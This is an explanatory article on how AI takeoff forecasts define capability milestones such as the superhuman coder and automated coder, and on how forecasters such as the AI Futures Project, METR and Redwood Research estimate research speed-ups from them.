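# Capability Milestones in AI Takeoff Forecasts: Automated Coder, Superhuman Coder and Beyond

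## What is a capability milestone, and what does it do in a takeoff forecast?

A capability milestone is a description of what an AI system can do, ideally precise enough that people could agree on whether a given system does it. Forecasters need milestones to estimate how long AI takeoff will last, which is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human abilities. Two rough examples are "AI does all the coding at a leading AI company" and "AI far outdoes the best human at every cognitive task." A takeoff forecast estimates the time from one to the other.

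The best-known milestones come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published AI 2027, a scenario of the next few years, in April 2025. A supplement to the scenario, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), uses four: a superhuman coder, which does a company's coding far faster than its engineers; a superhuman AI researcher, which replaces the scientists too; a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best of those scientists; and artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. Three of the four concern AI research because AI that speeds up this research brings forward the next, better AI, which may speed it up further. This feedback loop makes the speed of a takeoff depend a lot on how AI companies do research and which parts of that work AI can take over.

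### The research loop

A researcher at an AI company has an idea, such as a change to the way a model learns, and someone codes it. The team trains a small model with the change on the company's chips and uses the result to shape the next idea. Ideas that work get larger tests, and those that pass go into the company's next big model.

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide this loop into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them, interpreting results) and experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring). Forecasters call skill at selection "research taste". They mostly expect AI to master coding first, because checking whether a program passes its tests is easier than judging whether research was worth doing.

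Every turn of the loop also uses computing power, or "compute". In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch of a typical month, most of a company's compute goes into one large training run. The research teams share what remains, and each does about one small training run a week. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and that without researchers there would be no good ideas to test.

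Much faster coding speeds up research only moderately, because experiments still have to run and people still have to discuss them. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that AI made coding about 100 times faster, and estimated that research as a whole would go about 5 times faster. Most of that gain comes from getting more out of the same chips. A company could give all its research compute to its most important project for a while, since that team would no longer leave the chips idle while it wrote code (a gain of 1.5 to 3 times, they guessed). Teams could also look for smaller experiments that answer the same question, and AI could catch bugs before they ruin a run (1.2 to 2 times each). With a couple of smaller adjustments, these guesses multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. They settled on 5, which they called just a guess.

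Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that better research taste could speed up AI progress beyond the limit set by Amdahl's law, which is often cited against fast takeoffs. Under that law, if AI does a fraction $f$ of the work instantly and humans do the rest at their old pace, the whole job speeds up by at most $1/(1-f)$, so automating half the work can only double the speed. They reply that this limits only how quickly a company gets through a given list of experiments. An AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the rate of progress even if nobody implemented them any faster. The reply seems right, but it leaves open how much better than the best humans an AI could choose, and there is little evidence on that.

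### Three measures of speed

People who report that AI has made research "three times faster" may mean quite different things. Three measures matter most for takeoff forecasts:

- **Coding uplift** is the factor by which AI speeds up the coding work of a company's engineers.
- **Labour uplift** is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of all research staff, with thinking, writing and meetings counted in.
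- **The progress multiplier** is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it, on a fixed amount of compute. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without.

The AI Futures Project's later texts call the progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift".

One case shows how far apart the three can be. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated what this would mean for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. In Cobb-Douglas, the simplest standard model, total output is the quantity of code times the quantity of other work, each raised to the power of its share of the time. Eight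 times the code then gives a labour uplift of $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8.

The progress multiplier is smaller than the labour uplift because research also needs compute. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, suggested that software progress is roughly proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute unchanged, a labour uplift of 2.8 then gives a multiplier of about 1.8. A company could therefore truthfully report 8, 2.8 or 1.8 at the same moment, depending on which quantity it measured.

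These numbers are all uncertain. The figure of 8 measures the increase in code written, which equals coding uplift only if people spend the same share of their time coding as before. They could be 23 times as fast per hour and have cut coding to 17% of their time, or less than 5 times as fast and have raised it to 83%. Kwa found that labour uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 across that range, so it is the more reliable measure, provided that the extra code is worth as much as the old. It may not be, because AI often writes longer code for the same job, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa's central estimate of labour uplift was 2.5. Greenblatt found values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for his exponent, which would turn a labour uplift of 4 into a multiplier of 1.5 to 2.6.

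Labour uplift is also ambiguous. Four times the labour could mean that everyone works four times as fast or that the company has four times as many people, and the second is worth much less. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 forecasts, having 100 times as many coders is worth about as much as having coders 10 times as fast.

Overall AI progress is broader than any of the three because companies also train on more chips each year. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to software, so a labour uplift of 4 speeds up software by 2.15 times but AI as a whole by only 1.75 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress is a much bigger deal than staff who are 1.7 times as productive. Greenblatt's figures explain why, since they imply that staff would have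 to be about 3.7 times as productive to speed up overall progress that much.

Two more quantities describe the AI itself rather than its effect on the work. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company with 2.6 times the compute and software 5 times as efficient has 13 times the effective compute. More efficient software needs less compute to reach the same ability, so the efficiency number depends on which test of ability one picks, as the AI Futures Project noted in August 2026. Time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes humans. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours, so its 50% time horizon was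 about five hours.

### Timelines and takeoff

A timelines forecast estimates when a milestone will arrive, while a takeoff forecast estimates how long it will take to get from one milestone to another. AI 2027 included both: its *Timelines Forecast* runs from the present to the superhuman coder, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast starts at that milestone.

For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland first guessed how long humans would need to cross it without AI help and without more compute. They guessed four years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher (unless the first superhuman coder already had the missing skills, which they gave a 15% chance). Then they guessed a progress multiplier of 5 at the start of the gap and 25 at the end. Four years of human work takes about ten months at a multiplier of 5 and two months at 25. Their simulation raised the multiplier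 gradually and gave a median of 0.3 years, or a little under four months. In this kind of forecast, a milestone thus marks the end of a gap and a point at which the forecaster has to commit to a progress multiplier.

The length of the takeoff depends on which milestones one picks. In the median case of the April 2025 forecast, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the superhuman AI researcher in July, the superintelligent AI researcher in November and artificial superintelligence in April 2028. Here are four ways to measure that one sequence of events:

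| Takeoff starts with | Takeoff ends with | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Artificial superintelligence | 13 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Artificial superintelligence | 9 months |
| Superhuman coder | Superintelligent AI researcher | 8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 4 months |

The rows all describe the same predicted events. (The dates were very uncertain, with an 80% interval for superintelligence that ran from June 2027 to after 2100.) Forecasters do start measuring takeoff at different milestones. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa counts everything up to the superhuman AI researcher as timelines and only what follows as takeoff, whereas in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, takeoff starts four months before that milestone. Someone who hears "13 months" from one forecaster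 and "9 months" from another might think the second expects a faster takeoff, even though the two agree on every date.

The same evidence can also move the two kinds of forecast by different amounts. After METR estimated in November 2026 that the speed of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards an earlier date for full automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an explosive takeoff after it. Faster progress now means that less work remains before full automation. Whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards depends on other things, such as whether a shortage of compute for experiments later slows progress.

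### What a definition has to settle

To make a capability milestone usable, a forecaster has to specify which work AI must automate (coding alone, research taste as well, or all work that people do at a computer) and how completely. Without those details, two people could watch the same events and disagree for years about whether "AI has automated research at the leading company." In Kwa's model, AI approaches 100% automation of AI research but never reaches it, so he forecasts the date of 99%. In the AI Futures Model, AI can fully automate coding, so that milestone can have a date.

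A milestone also depends on whether the AI must match a company's average researcher or its best one, and the gap between them is probably large. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times. Eight friends' answers are weak evidence for the exact figure, but they are enough to show that "as good as a human researcher" can mean very different levels of ability.

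Speed and number of copies matter because a single AI that matches the best engineer at human speed adds only one engineer's work. The AI 2027 definitions require 30 times the speed and 30 copies per human researcher. A limit on compute matters because, without one, a system that needed a whole data centre to replace one person would qualify. The superhuman coder must run on at most 5% of the company's compute.

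The least obvious choice is the date of the company used for comparison. A company may hire fewer people as AI takes over more work, which makes "30 copies per researcher" easier to reach even if the AI is no better. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this by using the headcount they would have projected in 2025 assuming no automation. The AI Futures Model instead uses a thought experiment in which a present-day company is given the future AI.

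The details of a milestone's definition matter more as the milestone gets closer. Ajeya Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. If one definition would be met three years after another, switching to the later one doubles the wait for someone who expects the first to be met in three years, but adds less than a tenth for someone who expects it in forty.

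### Stronger and weaker milestones

One milestone is stronger than another if any system that meets the first must also meet the second, which can be determined from their definitions. In AI 2027, the superhuman AI researcher must do everything the superhuman coder does, at the same speed and in the same numbers, and must also have the best researchers' taste. It is therefore the stronger milestone, and the superhuman coder cannot arrive after it. The definitions do not determine how much time separates the two. They could arrive together, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's 15% is the probability that they do.

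Some pairs of milestones have no fixed order, because each definition is more demanding than the other in some respect. Cotra has defined AI research as fully automated when a company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. An AI with good judgement that worked at a modest pace could pass that test without coding 30 times as fast as the company's top engineer. A superhuman coder with poor research taste could fail it, leaving the company stuck within weeks of the scientists' departure. Neither milestone implies the other, so the definitions don't settle which will come first, and a forecast of the time between them could be negative.

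Forecasters can put milestones in the wrong order even when reaching one logically implies reaching the other. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that beat humans at every possible task without help, and 2116, 69 years later, for machines that could fully take over every human occupation. The second date should be no later than the first, because machines that outperform people at every possible task can do the tasks that make up every occupation.

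## What does a superhuman coder have to do?

Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch gave the full definition of a superhuman coder in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* in April 2025. A company must be able to run 30 agents for every research engineer it employs, using 5% of its compute. Each agent must complete the coding tasks in AI research on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents must also be able to do the coding in every researcher's field.

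### The clauses of the definition

Coding here includes implementing experiments, but not coming up with ideas or deciding which to pursue. A scientist who wants to test a new training method would describe it to the AI and get back a working experiment. Lifland and Jurkovic expected that before reaching the milestone, an AI would have to learn to change more than 20,000 lines of code in files totaling over 500,000 lines, work from a vague description with no ready-made tests, and handle several codebases that depend on each other. The share of a company's code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how near the milestone is. Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, but engineers can reach a figure like that while still planning the work, splitting it up and correcting the results.

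The comparison with the company's best engineer sets a higher bar than most tests of AI. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a response to the forecast, notes that METR's coding tasks compare AI with "competent" people, not with the best person at a leading company. Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the humans in the comparison work without AI. If they used it, the bar would rise whenever their AI tools improved.

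The factor of 30 applies to the time it takes to finish a task, excluding time spent waiting for experiments to run. If a job takes the best engineer a 40-hour week, an agent has to finish it in 80 minutes, whether by writing code faster or by making fewer false starts.

The limit of 5% is roughly the share of compute that Kokotajlo and Lifland projected companies would be spending on automated research by then. An "agent" can be several copies of a model that attempt a task in parallel and keep the best attempt. In their 2027 projection for the superhuman AI researcher, which has to meet the same speed and number requirements, the leading company has computing power equal to 10 million H100s (an Nvidia AI chip). It uses 5% of that to run 200,000 copies of a model, which do the work of 50,000 agents at the required speed, or four copies and ten chips per agent.

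The speed and cost requirements make the milestone harder to reach. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that an AI that could do all the coding at human speed and cost would still be six or seven months of progress away from it, at the 2024 pace.

The two AI 2027 forecasts also differ on which humans to count. Lifland and Jurkovic count research engineers, while Kokotajlo and Lifland count all researchers. For a company with 300 research engineers and 200 other researchers, the first version requires 9,000 agents and the second 15,000, so each agent would have to run on 40% less compute. The difference is small if the cost of a given ability falls tenfold a year, because it would then fall by 40% in under three months. A tenfold yearly fall is near the slow end of the trends Lifland looked at.

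### What the two factors of 30 are worth

The 9,000 agents at this company, each 30 times as fast as its best engineer, are nominally worth 270,000 of that engineer, or 900 for every human research engineer. Lifland described the same thing to AXRP as a choice between two workforces. If the company copied its human coders 30 times and sped them all up 30 times, it should be indifferent between that workforce and the superhuman coder. (This version is a bit easier to meet, because the average coder isn't as good as the best one.)

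Working 30 times faster is worth more than having 30 times as many copies, because much of research has to happen in order. An engineer who needs to see one result before writing the next piece of code finishes sooner by working faster, but 29 extra colleagues would have to wait for the same result. A fast worker can also replace 30 ordinary ones by doing 30 jobs one after another in the time each of them would take to do one.

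Kokotajlo and Lifland put numbers on this when they estimated what full automation of research would bring. Speeding up every researcher 30 times would make software progress about 7 times as fast, they thought, and having 30 times as many researchers would multiply that by only another 3 (with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6). The 7 rests on informal polls. From these they guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would progress at 40% of their normal pace. Someone who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work, and Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated that each of those hours would be 22% as productive as normal. Thirty times 22% is about 7. (The formula they give actually yields 26%, which would make it nearly 8.)

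The AI Futures Model, in which 100 times as many coders are equivalent to a 10-fold increase in speed, gives a similar result. At that rate, 30 times as many coders are equivalent to about a 5.5-fold increase in speed, so the superhuman coder is equivalent to a coding staff about 160 times as fast, rather than 900. Kokotajlo and Lifland's round figure in the earlier forecast was 100.

### Why coding 100 times faster gives a multiplier of about 5

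The multiplier of 5 rests on Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses about five effects:

| Effect of fast, cheap coding | Change in research speed |
|---|---|
| The company can put all its research compute behind one project at a time | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Teams find smaller experiments that answer the same question | 1.2 to 2 times |
| AI catches bugs before a run, watches the run and stops it once the answer is clear | 1.2 to 2 times |
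| Each experiment tests more variables or rules out more explanations | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| The AI coders are copies of each other and share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 times |

The first effect is the largest. Suppose a company gives its best project 20% of its research compute. Giving that project all of the compute today would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote its next experiment. Once coding takes almost no time, the project can use all the chips continuously and go about 5 times as fast. The other projects have to wait, so the company doesn't run many more experiments in total, but it gains by running the most valuable ones first. If its scientists can't tell which experiments those are, most of this gain disappears, and the other four effects multiply to only about 2.8.

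This method may overstate the total. When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied it to the superhuman AI researcher, they got a multiplier of 417, found that too high, and settled on 25. They also cite a survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates of how much faster AI progress would be averaged about 5, but their guesses for the separate effects multiplied to about 14. If Kokotajlo and Lifland's guesses for the superhuman coder were inflated by the same proportion, the true multiplier would be about 2.

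On the other hand, they left out some likely gains. A superhuman coder would probably help a little with choosing experiments, and it could build richer environments for training the next AI. In the timelines forecast, Jurkovic's median for the multiplier was 5.5 and Lifland's was 8.5, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40. Lifland later told AXRP that in the AI Futures Model, even unlimited coding labour gives a multiplier of only about 15 if compute and research taste don't change.

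### Is this a bet against Amdahl's law?

A multiplier of 5 looks too high under plain Amdahl's law. If coding fills a fraction $f$ of the research cycle and becomes 100 times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/100}.$$

For the formula to give a speed-up of 5, coding would have to take up about 81% of the cycle. The speed-up is 2 if coding takes up half the cycle, which is Kwa's figure and was roughly the median view of the people he asked.

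But Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions. Most of Kokotajlo and Lifland's effects come from doing research differently, by using plentiful code to save scarce compute. How much this helps depends on how well code can make up for a shortage of other inputs, which economists measure with the "elasticity of substitution". At an elasticity of 0, extra code is no use without more of everything else, as in Amdahl's law. An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas model, and at higher values code makes up for other inputs more easily.

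The answer matters a lot at this scale. The table below applies Kwa's formula to a 100-fold coding speedup, assuming researchers initially spend half their time coding. It then converts the labour uplift to a progress multiplier using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Labour uplift | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
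| 1 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 8.6 |

On these assumptions, a multiplier of 5 needs an elasticity of about 1.25.

Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code is some evidence against the plain version of Amdahl's law. Kwa argues that if extra code had been useless without more of everything else, people who used to spend half their time coding would at most have doubled their output of code. He thinks the elasticity is at least 0.5, because anything lower would imply that Anthropic's staff now code implausibly fast and spend implausibly little time on it. That still allows a multiplier of 1.9. The argument also depends on people writing extra code only when it is the best use of their time, which Kwa doubts is always true. His colleagues at METR now generate plenty of code that they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks.

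The blogger Steve Newman made the best-known case against the forecast's multipliers in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He mainly targeted the later milestones, for which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave multipliers of 25, 250 and 2,000. He argued that speed-ups that large are possible only if AI speeds up nearly everything, and that building a model involves a lot besides experiments, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. If AI gave no help with 1% of the work, progress could go at most 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this objection by saying that an AI could get around Amdahl's law by choosing better experiments. Newman replied that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after it can implement them. If he is right, their answer does little to support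 the multiplier for the superhuman coder, which might choose experiments no better than people do.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. Newman quotes him in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* as saying that each milestone refers to "the capability of the weakest bottlenecking capability". A superhuman coder has to outdo all research engineers at all pure engineering tasks, so by definition no engineering task is left for humans to do slowly. (Greenblatt later allowed that "all" might be too strong.) He thought the serious objection was a shortage of compute. In pure mathematics, which he treated as needing no compute, he expected that a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, running at 1,000 times human speed, would make progress more than 1,000 times as fast.

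Newman accepted the correction and withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone, though he still found the largest multipliers hard to believe. He said he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach, since they required more than he had thought. This seems right to me for any definition of a milestone, because requiring more makes a large speed-up easier to defend but an early date harder to defend.

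Greenblatt's reply is weaker for the superhuman coder than for the later milestones, because scientists still do everything except the engineering. He granted that Newman's point had some force there, but doubted that it would change the overall forecast much. One of the AI 2027 authors also replied that their analysis already took bottlenecks into account. That is fair for the superhuman coder, since they estimated that a 100-fold speed-up in coding would speed up research only 5-fold. The true figure could still be higher or lower, depending on how well code can replace compute and judgement when coding is 100 times as fast, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

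### What the definition leaves out

An AI doesn't need any research taste to count as a superhuman coder, but Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first one to have at least the taste of the median researcher at a leading company. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed the 25th percentile in one of their calculations. They guessed that without human guidance, such an AI would be worth more than the median researcher, because its engineering would make up for its poor taste, but less than a researcher at the 90th percentile. Two companies with superhuman coders could therefore progress at quite different speeds.

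The authors also never listed the activities their milestones cover. In a comment Newman quotes, Lifland says they meant to include everything researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AI better at AI research. He says he would probably treat data collection separately, but that he had not put much effort into drawing the line. A company whose AI did all the coding could therefore still have to wait for people to gather data.

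Finally, the definition depends on what a company could run, even if it isn't running it yet. A company might reach the milestone months before its results showed it, while its staff worked out how to use 9,000 engineers who each finish a week's work in 80 minutes. The AI Futures Project dropped both factors of 30 in December 2025, when it built its new model around the automated coder, a weaker milestone that requires AI only to match the output of a company's human coders.

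## What does an automated coder have to do, and how much weaker is it?

An automated coder is an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding on its own and get as much done as the company's human coders would without AI. A superhuman coder has to outdo those human coders by a factor of hundreds. The AI Futures Project has described the automated coder in several ways since December 2025, with slightly different meanings.

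### Three wordings

In its December 2025 post, the AI Futures Project introduced the automated coder as an AI that can fully automate a company's coding work, "replacing the project's entire coding staff." A footnote gives the version used in the model, which tests for parity with human coders. In this hypothetical test, a present-day AI company gets the future AI and may use 5% of its compute to run it, but loses all its human coders. The AI is an automated coder if the company goes as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI.

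In 2026 the forecasters began to describe the milestone as a choice an AI company would make. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) places it at the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses almost the same words, and later describes a company that would rather hire only AIs than only humans.

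The parity test and the lay-off test both compare a company where only AIs code with one where only humans code, and both leave the researchers in place. Neither covers the company as it is, with people and AIs coding together. The phrase about replacing the entire staff contains no comparison, so a reader could easily think human coders would have nothing left to contribute. The AI Futures Project's home page could cause the same misunderstanding, since it says the group forecasts when AIs will "fully automate software engineering."

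The parity test and the lay-off test can also give different dates. The parity test holds staff and compute at present-day levels, but a company deciding whether to lay people off would consider the staff and compute it has at the time. In Kwa's model, for example, human labour doubles every year until 2029 while compute grows 2.6-fold a year. After two years the company would have 4 times as many people to replace and 6.8 times as much compute to do it with, or 1.7 times as much compute per person. This makes the lay-off test a bit easier to pass, and it gets easier still if the company stops hiring coders because AI does their work.

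The lay-off test also has no 5% limit on compute. A company that had laid off its engineers could give the AI coders a fifth of its compute if it thought the extra code was worth the lost experiments. It would also consider cost as well as speed, so saved salaries would count in favour of the AIs, while severance pay and the loss of people who know the company's systems would count against them.

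These differences probably matter less than they seem to. If the cost of a given ability falls tenfold a year, having 1.7 times the compute brings the milestone forward by about three months, and having 4 times the compute by about seven. The misunderstanding about replacement matters more, because an AI can equal a company's human coders while the company still badly needs the humans.

### Why parity doesn't make human coders useless

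Coding consists of many kinds of task, and an AI may be far better than people at some and worse at others. Whether it equals the human staff overall depends on how well its strengths make up for its weaknesses. The AI Futures Model adds up the tasks with a CES function (short for "constant elasticity of substitution"), a standard formula in economics. If a share $s_i$ of the tasks is of type $i$, and coders produce $x_i$ on tasks of that type, their total output is

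$$Y = \left(\sum_i s_i \, x_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

The exponent $\rho$ sets how easily extra output on one task makes up for low output on another. In his METR note, Kwa gives the model's value as −2, which he calls very weak substitution. This corresponds to an elasticity of one third, between Amdahl's law (0) and Cobb-Douglas (1). At −2, the total depends mostly on the weakest tasks. Halving the output on a task makes its term in the sum four times as large, which lowers the total, while doubling the output on a task where it is already high barely changes the total.

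Here is a toy example with invented numbers. A company's human coders, working alone, produce 1 unit on every type of task, so their total is 1. The AIs produce 100 units on 90% of the tasks but only 0.316 on the other 10%. Those might be tasks like working out why a huge training run keeps crashing. Without humans, the AIs produce

$$\left(0.9 \times 100^{-2} + 0.1 \times 0.316^{-2}\right)^{-1/2} \approx 1.$$

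The AIs equal the human staff, so they pass the parity test, even though they do a tenth of the work at less than a third of the human rate.

Now suppose the company keeps its engineers. It would be a waste to have them do tasks on which the AIs already produce 100, so the company moves them all to the weak 10%. With ten times as many people on each of those tasks, they produce 10 units instead of 1, and the AIs add their 0.316. The total is then

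$$\left(0.9 \times 100^{-2} + 0.1 \times 10.316^{-2}\right)^{-1/2} \approx 31.$$

The engineers therefore raise output from 1 to 31. The company is indifferent between firing them and switching off the AIs, in the sense that either would cut its coding output by 97%.

It also helps to vary how good the AIs are at the weak tasks, leaving everything else the same:

| AI output on the weak 10% of tasks | AIs alone | AIs and humans together |
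|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.316 (the automated coder) | 1 | 31 |
| 3.16 | 10 | 39 |
| 100 | 100 | 101 |

Human coders become nearly useless only in the last row, where they add about 1%. In the second row they are as valuable as they could be. The company's actual output hardly changes as the AIs go from helpless at the weak tasks to passing the parity test, so people at the company might not notice when they reach the milestone.

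The top row shows why the milestone still requires full automation, in the sense that an automated coder must be able to do every kind of coding, even if it does some of it slowly. With this exponent, AIs that can't do some of the tasks at all produce nothing on their own, however good they are at the rest.

The AI Futures Model can produce an automated coder only if AI eventually becomes able to do 100% of coding tasks. In the model, the automated share of tasks follows an S-shaped curve as AI improves. The curve levels off at 105% by default, so it passes 100% at some finite level of ability. Kwa finds the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary. The AI Futures Project argues that a curve levelling off at exactly 100% would be unrealistic, because humans would always do some important coding tasks better. That seems a good reason to let the curve pass 100%, but it doesn't establish how high the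 ceiling should be, and a lower ceiling would delay the automation of the last few tasks.

### How much AI speeds up coding by then

In the toy example, coding uplift at the milestone is 31. The full AI Futures Model gives 32 in its median case, and Kokotajlo uses 20. He put the actual uplift in August 2026 at 2.

He and his co-authors chose a figure below 32 because the model doesn't account for AIs doing coding tasks less efficiently than humans. In the model, as soon as AI can do a task, it does it somewhat faster than people. A real AI might at first do the last few tasks slowly and expensively, as in the toy example. It would then pass the parity test earlier, when it was speeding up the rest of the work by less.

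The uplift depends heavily on how uneven the AIs' abilities are. Suppose the AIs still produce 100 on their strong tasks and still exactly equal the humans overall, but the share of tasks they are weak at changes. Moving the humans to the weak tasks gives an uplift of only about 4 if those are half of all coding tasks, about 20 if they are 14%, and about 100 if they are 1%. An automated coder that is superb at almost everything and terrible at a few things is therefore much more useful alongside people than one that is mediocre at half the job. Because the uplift varies so much with this share, a simple example can reproduce the model's uplift of about 31, and the agreement is no evidence that the number is right.

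A reader of the August post similarly objected that AI might greatly speed up human coders and yet be able to do nothing without them. The reader concluded that the forecasters need evidence of AIs working independently. The toy example supports this objection, since AIs that produce nothing alone give an uplift of 30 and an automated coder gives 31. The full model can still connect uplift to the milestone because it assumes a particular spread of difficulty among coding tasks, which determines how many tasks AI can't yet do at each level of uplift. If the real spread has a long tail of tasks that AI masters long after most others, companies could reach an uplift of 20 and still be far from an automated coder.

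An uplift of 32 is also probably smaller than it sounds. The AI Futures Project derives coding uplift from the total amount of coding labour, human and AI, so 32 seems to mean the equivalent of 32 times as many coders. In the model, that is equivalent to the existing staff working 5.7 times as fast, and 20 times as many coders is equivalent to the staff working 4.5 times as fast.

### The automated coder and the superhuman coder compared

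In December 2025, the AI Futures Project restated the superhuman coder milestone in the same form as the parity test. Both milestones compare a human coding staff with AIs working alone, but they differ in how strong the staff is.

| | Automated coder | Superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | The company's human coders as they are, without AI | A staff as good as the company's best coder |
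| Speed | No separate requirement | 30 times human speed |
| Copies | No separate requirement | 30 for each human |
| Compute | 5% of a present-day company's | 5% of the company's |
| AI output without humans, as a speed-up of the human staff | 1 | About 160 |

"No separate requirement" means that any combination of speed and number of agents qualifies if its output is high enough. A thousand slow agents or ten very fast ones could pass the parity test. The 160 in the last row comes from the model's exchange rate between speed and number of agents. It ignores the difference between the best coder and the average one, so the true gap is larger.

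Any superhuman coder is also an automated coder, because an AI workforce that equals a much faster, larger and more skilled staff must at least equal the ordinary one. Compute limits could in principle create an exception, since a superhuman coder might need 5% of the much larger amount of compute a company will have in a few years, while the parity test allows only 5% of what a company has today. But a superhuman coder exceeds parity by a wide margin. With a hundredth of the compute, a company could still run 0.3 agents per human engineer, each 30 times as fast as the best engineer, which is at least nine engineers' worth of work per human engineer. At Kwa's growth rate, a company's compute would take nearly five years to grow a hundredfold.

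However, passing the parity test doesn't make an AI a superhuman coder. The AIs in the toy example pass, but they would have to produce hundreds of times as much on their own to qualify.

A company's coding would speed up by much less than 160-fold between the two milestones, because the company still has its engineers when it reaches the automated coder. With both engineers and AIs, its coding already goes about as fast as it would if its staff worked 5.7 times as fast (taking the model's uplift of 32 as a number of coders), so reaching 160 is a further speed-up of nearly 30-fold. The difference between the milestones is therefore much larger for AIs working alone, but they can catch up quickly because every improvement at their weakest tasks raises their total output almost in proportion.

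With Lifland's parameters, the December 2025 model put the automated coder roughly a year before the superhuman coder, in late 2030 and December 2031 respectively. The gap is approximate because the late 2030 date is the median of many simulations, while December 2031 comes from a single run with every parameter at its median. The gap is shorter if progress is faster. In its August 2026 check on AI 2027's predictions, the AI Futures Project interpreted the scenario's automated coder as arriving at the start of 2027, only about two months before its superhuman coder.

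Lifland and Jurkovic earlier guessed that getting from human speed and cost to a superhuman coder would take six or seven months, which falls between these estimates. None of these figures rests on direct evidence, but in all of them the gap in time is small compared with the gap in output.

### Why the authors changed their headline milestone

The superhuman coder was the headline milestone of the AI 2027 timelines forecast. The December 2025 post explains its replacement in a brief footnote, which says the automated coder has a weaker efficiency requirement. The structure of the new model suggests a possible reason for weakening it. In the model's three stages, AI automates coding, then automates research taste, and then improves itself after human researchers have become obsolete. The automated coder marks the end of the first stage. Keeping the superhuman coder's two factors of 30 would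 have placed the milestone later, at a point where nothing in particular changes in the model.

Dropping the factors of 30 also separates the question of whether AI can do all of a company's coding from how cheaply and quickly it can do it. An AI that could do all the coding, but only at twice human speed, would be a very important development, yet it wouldn't have counted as a superhuman coder.

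The change makes the authors' forecasts harder to compare over time. The table shows their own medians, which combine the models' results with their wider judgement:

| | Superhuman coder, forecast in April 2025 | Automated coder, forecast around January 2026 | Automated coder, forecast in April 2026 | Automated coder, forecast in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | November 2027 |
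| Lifland | 2030 | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | January 2030 |

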